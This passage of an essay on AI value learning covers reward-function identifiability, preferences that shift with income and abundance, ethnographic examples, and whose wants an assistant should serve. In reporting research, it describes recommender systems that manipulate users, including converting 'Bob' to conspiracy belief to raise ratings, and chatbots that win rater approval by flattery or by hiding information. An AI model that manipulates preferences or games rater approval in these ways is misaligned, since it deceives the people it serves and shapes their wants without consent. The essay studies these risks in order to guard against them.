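| He needs 60 and adds 20% of the rest | 68 | 88 | 248 |
| She needs 20 and adds 60% of the rest | 68 | 128 | 608 |
| The system assumes a constant 68% | 68 | 136 | 680 |

No amount of data at an income of 100 can distinguish these rules from each other or from many others that fit, such as needing 36 and spending half of the rest on basics. Small variations in income help only a little. As income rises from 95 to 105, the man's spending on basics rises from 67 to 69 and the woman's from 65 to 71, a difference that ordinary weekly variation could easily hide.

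Theorists have shown that the problem is general. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that infinitely many reward functions fit what a person does in a single task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several can fit equally well even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that two of these can imply very different behaviour after even a slight change in conditions. That is a worst case, since in the budget example a small rise in income produces only a small error, while a tenfold rise produces a large one.

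The remedy is to watch people in more than one set of conditions. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a system can recover a reward function by observing people who share it in at least two sufficiently different environments, or one person whose environment changes. Observing the man and the woman once with an income of 200 would be enough to tell their wants apart.

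This works only if the reward function is the same in both environments. Suppose the woman's taste for comfort weakens as she grows richer, so that at 200 she puts about 38% of the remainder into basics instead of the earlier 60%. She now spends 88 on basics, as the man does. A system that assumed fixed preferences would mistake her for him, and at an income of 1,000 it would set aside 248 for her basics when she wanted about 390. The mistake would show if both incomes fell back to 100, because he would return to spending 68 on basics and she would spend about 50.

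A value-learning system could not change people's incomes to see how their choices respond. It could more easily compare rich and poor people who are alive today, but that comparison assumes that both groups have the same underlying wants. If Doepke and Zilibotti are right that English landowners and artisans taught their children different tastes, a system that learned from landowners would have misjudged what an artisan would do with a fortune.

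The ethnographic cases supply some of the missing observations. A system that had assumed constant shares would have predicted far too many sweet potatoes for the Siane after steel axes arrived. Each case describes only one people, though, so a rule based on Siane gardens may not apply to Cree trappers.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose that a system should keep every reward function that fits the data and choose the option that does best in the worst case. If the only candidates were the man and the woman with unchanged tastes, a system trying to limit its largest error would set aside 428 of an income of 1,000 for basics, which is 180 more than he wants and 180 less than she wants.

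### If goods do become cheap

Nobody knows whether incomes will rise tenfold, or whether AI will bring abundance at all. AI has made some things much cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI was falling about thirteenfold a year. But Android Authority reported in December 2026 that demand from AI data centres had made memory chips scarce and phones more expensive. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook lists slow grid connections among the limits on new data centres.

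*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) models an economy in which automation makes one good cheap while another, such as land, stays in fixed supply. A low price does not guarantee abundance, because people may buy so much more of the cheap good that they spend as much on it as before. If they spend less on it, the money goes to other things. In the simplest version of the model, total rent on land equals the economy's other resources minus spending on the automated good. If those resources are 100 and spending on the automated good falls from 40 to 10, rent rises from 60 to 90. People who own no land may then pay more for housing, even though software is cheap.

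Song's model is purely theoretical and leaves out rivalry for rank, which would probably push the price of scarce goods up further. If AI does make material needs easy to meet, a system that learned what people wanted beforehand will face the difficulties below, and rivalry for rank may move to whatever stays scarce.

### Wants that depend on other people

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises a second common assumption, that each person's preferences are independent of other people's preferences and of social norms. Sometimes people follow a norm only because it is convenient. In other cases, concern for others is part of what they want, as when a parent wants a child to do well. A partial solution is to let each person's reward function include other people's satisfaction, but an AI system would still have no way to judge whether a social influence was good.

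Richard Lee's Ju/'hoansi neighbours customarily disparaged his Christmas ox, and a system that took their statements literally would have concluded that they didn't want it. Systems that learn from choices face a similar problem. A system that had watched the Hadza only in camp, where others could ask for a share, would not have expected so many of them to take extra in the private token game.

Rank is harder still, because a system can be right about what every individual wants and still do no good. If the status-seeking man had an income of 1,000, an assistant with a perfect model of him would help him spend 752 on display. If assistants did the same for each of his neighbours, everyone's rank would stay the same.

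*NFTs as a Data-Rich Test Bed* (2025) studies wants that depend on what others own, using digital collectibles, which have little practical use. In its model, owners gain satisfaction from having more than others and lose it from having less, and the loss counts at least as heavily as the gain. For example, if the weights are 0.5 for being ahead and 0.8 for being behind, and one person has 10 while another has 4, the first gains 3 and the second loses 4.8. The total is zero when they have the same amount and negative otherwise, so no distribution of the goods can raise their total satisfaction from rank above zero. The model also includes a benefit from owning what many others own, so people can still gain together by joining a fashion.

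### Systems that change the wants they serve

Carroll and colleagues ask what a system should do when its own actions can change the reward function. In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at -100 points, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. A system that adds up his ratings as they occur has a total of zero after two and 100 after three, so its best plan by that measure is to convert him.

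A system can change what people want without anyone intending it. Recommender systems commonly learn from clicks, and a click reflects what a person wants at that moment, after seeing what the system has shown them. Carroll and colleagues prove that in simple cases where a person's wants can change only once and irreversibly, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change whenever the changed person would give it a higher average score.

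Chatbot training can create a similar incentive. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot may score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. If developers instead learn a user's reward function once and then optimise it, the system may hold the user to what they wanted at the start. A therapy chatbot that learned a man's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought might keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

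Planning over a shorter period would save Bob, but a system that plans only one step ahead will offer clickbait, because it doesn't account for the trust it loses later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly for that reason. They then compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation should count.

| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | Its cost |
|---|---|---|
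| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | Ignores earlier objections, so it invites manipulation |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Holds people to old wants and can leave them unhappy later |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still influence them badly |
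| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave the natural course of preferences unchanged | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next moment only | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that someone has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every self the person might become, all of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

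Even a system that is faithful to a person's own ambition can harm him. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would dislike the life. A system that serves his initial reward encourages him to become one, and continues even when he is miserable. The last notion in the table would protect him, but it would also stop the system from doing much for anyone whose possible selves disagree. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept that systems will often not act or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people with no theory of how to do it still manage to help friends whose wants change.

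Abundance is a particular problem for the notions that depend on what a person would have wanted without the system. If AI makes goods cheap, then without the system goods would have stayed scarce, and the person's "natural" wants would be those of someone poorer. A system that kept to those wants would be like a trader who would sell the Siane only what they had wanted before they had steel.

There is some evidence that AI can already shift people's preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect might fade, and they may only have learned that the AI was better at this than they had expected. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed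 people through 12 sessions over three weeks, so the change it found is more than a first impression. People who come to find their friends hard work may want less of their company, even though nobody tried to persuade them to.

### Change, noise and delay

A system that tracks changing wants must first recognise when they change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady people's judgements are by asking them which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions within two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in a different order and layout each time. The researchers analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three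 sessions.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed most when the choice was hard. Simple models of each person's reasoning, fitted separately to each session, were less similar the further apart the sessions were, though the trend was weak. AI models that learned from an individual's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable people than for the most stable. The gap was five points for a larger model that learned from everyone's answers, but only because it predicted the stable people less accurately.

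Some participants came to rely more heavily on the factor they cared about most. They might have been tired, in which case a system should ignore the change, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which it was, and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons. The study covered days and used imaginary patients, so it provides little evidence about changes as slow as those among the Enga. It does give a rough idea of how much people's choices vary when nothing around them has changed, and anyone who claims that abundance altered people's wants would have to allow for that variation.

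Behaviour can also change for years while a preference stays the same. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) gives the example of an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during a negotiation because a manager told her to. People often make such compromises and later return to their values. A system that learned from what Kwakwaka'wakw people did in public during the potlatch ban would have wrongly concluded that they no longer cared for the ceremony.

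A system that updates too slowly causes a different problem. Tomašev and colleagues work out how far people would trail behind changing conditions if they relied on assistants that remember their old values. In their simplest case,

lag = speed of change × (*pull* + *update*) ÷ (*update* × *learning*),

where *pull* is the assistant's influence on its user, *update* is how fast it revises its picture of the user, and *learning* is how fast the user adapts from experience. With *learning* at 0.05 and no assistant, people trail by 20 steps' worth of change. An assistant with *pull* and *update* both at 0.1 doubles that to 40. Raising *update* to 0.5 brings it down to 24.

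Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a user is out of step with new conditions, an assistant should reduce its influence and revise its picture of the user faster. To do this, the assistant must know which values suit the new conditions. Their model includes this information, but an assistant in real life may not have it. When bride-prices rose among the Siane, the big men, the young husbands who owed them shells and the women who raised the pigs would probably have disagreed about which values suited life with steel axes.

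The delay may also be longer than a user's lifetime. Tomašev and colleagues cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people who grow up in scarcity value security and conformity more, while those who grow up in safer conditions value autonomy and self-expression more. If he was right, an assistant could serve its adult users faithfully for decades while their children come to want different things, much as Doepke and Zilibotti's merchants stayed thrifty while raising heirs who enjoyed leisure.

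### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want designers to stop treating changes in preference as a side effect. They argue that people's preferences have layers, from passing wants through practical goals to identity and lasting values, and that people form them partly through the tools and institutions they use. A Kwakwaka'wakw host might want blankets this autumn to give away at a winter potlatch, and want to hold the potlatch to be worthy of an ancestor's name. A system that learned only that he wanted blankets might find him something warmer from a cheaper supplier, even if it was unsuitable for the potlatch.

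The proposal would let a system improve people's lives as best it can, within limits on how it may change them. The system should not set a person's layers of preference against one another, and she should be able to endorse the result afterwards. It should limit how much it changes her preferences in total and how fast it changes them. It should not worsen factual errors that shape what she wants, and the less certain it is about her wants, the more it should keep her options open.

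Kanwal and Tran criticise the last of the eight notions in the table because doing nothing always satisfies it. They accept that influence is normal and try to limit it. To limit total change, they would compare a person's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, which for a teaching system might be a human tutor. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

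Testing whether people endorse the result afterwards has the same weakness as final reward, since someone whom a system has thoroughly persuaded will endorse the persuasion. The limit on total influence is meant to catch such cases. But Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the layers, how much influence to allow and which baseline to use, so nobody can apply the framework until those questions are settled.

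### Whose wants to serve

One way to deal with shifting wants is to look for lasting motives behind the goods people want. The cases give this some support, since people's desire for standing outlasted many of the goods through which they sought it. But a motive such as "standing" is too general to act on. If a system inferred only that a Siane man wanted respect, it could not determine whether to find him shells, a clean shirt for meeting officials or someone to help him speak in public. The motive would also give little guidance on how to help someone like Henry Cavendish, who preferred his laboratory to seeking status.

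A system could follow what people want now. This respects their right to change their minds. An assistant that kept offering beads to returned Siane labourers who had taken to soap and tobacco would have served them badly. But current wants may reflect pressure, passing circumstances or the system's own influence. An assistant that helped each Hawaiian chief buy whatever he asked for would have added to the debts that commoners had to pay off in sandalwood.

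Some researchers propose that an AI system act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it. This clearly applies to the western Enga who killed most of their pigs in the hope of getting giant ones, because their plan rested on a false belief. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that this approach can handle changes in wants that come from learning or reflection, but points out that some changes leave a person no better informed. An Enga leader's son who gave up the Tee for a career in government was not necessarily correcting a mistake. For such changes, the paper proposes that an assistant follow an agreed ideal of good assistance, which includes admitting uncertainty, leaving hard choices to the person and letting values grow without steering them. This is sensible advice, though people would still have to agree on when help becomes steering.

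The histories suggest that a system can change people's lives a great deal without trying to persuade them. Missionaries upset the standing of older Yir Yoront men just by handing out axes, and probably nobody set out to make the Hadza near the tourist camps more attached to their belongings. If AI makes goods plentiful, the goods may change what people want even if the assistants are neutral. Limiting the system's influence on wants looks like the most cautious course, but the limit would have to cover who receives what, as well as what an assistant says.

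None of these approaches can give everyone high rank. Assistants could make the rivalry less harmful by steering people towards ways of winning respect that help others. But an assistant that persuaded only its own user to spend less on display would lower that user's rank, so others would have to hold back too, as people do in a Ju/'hoansi camp.
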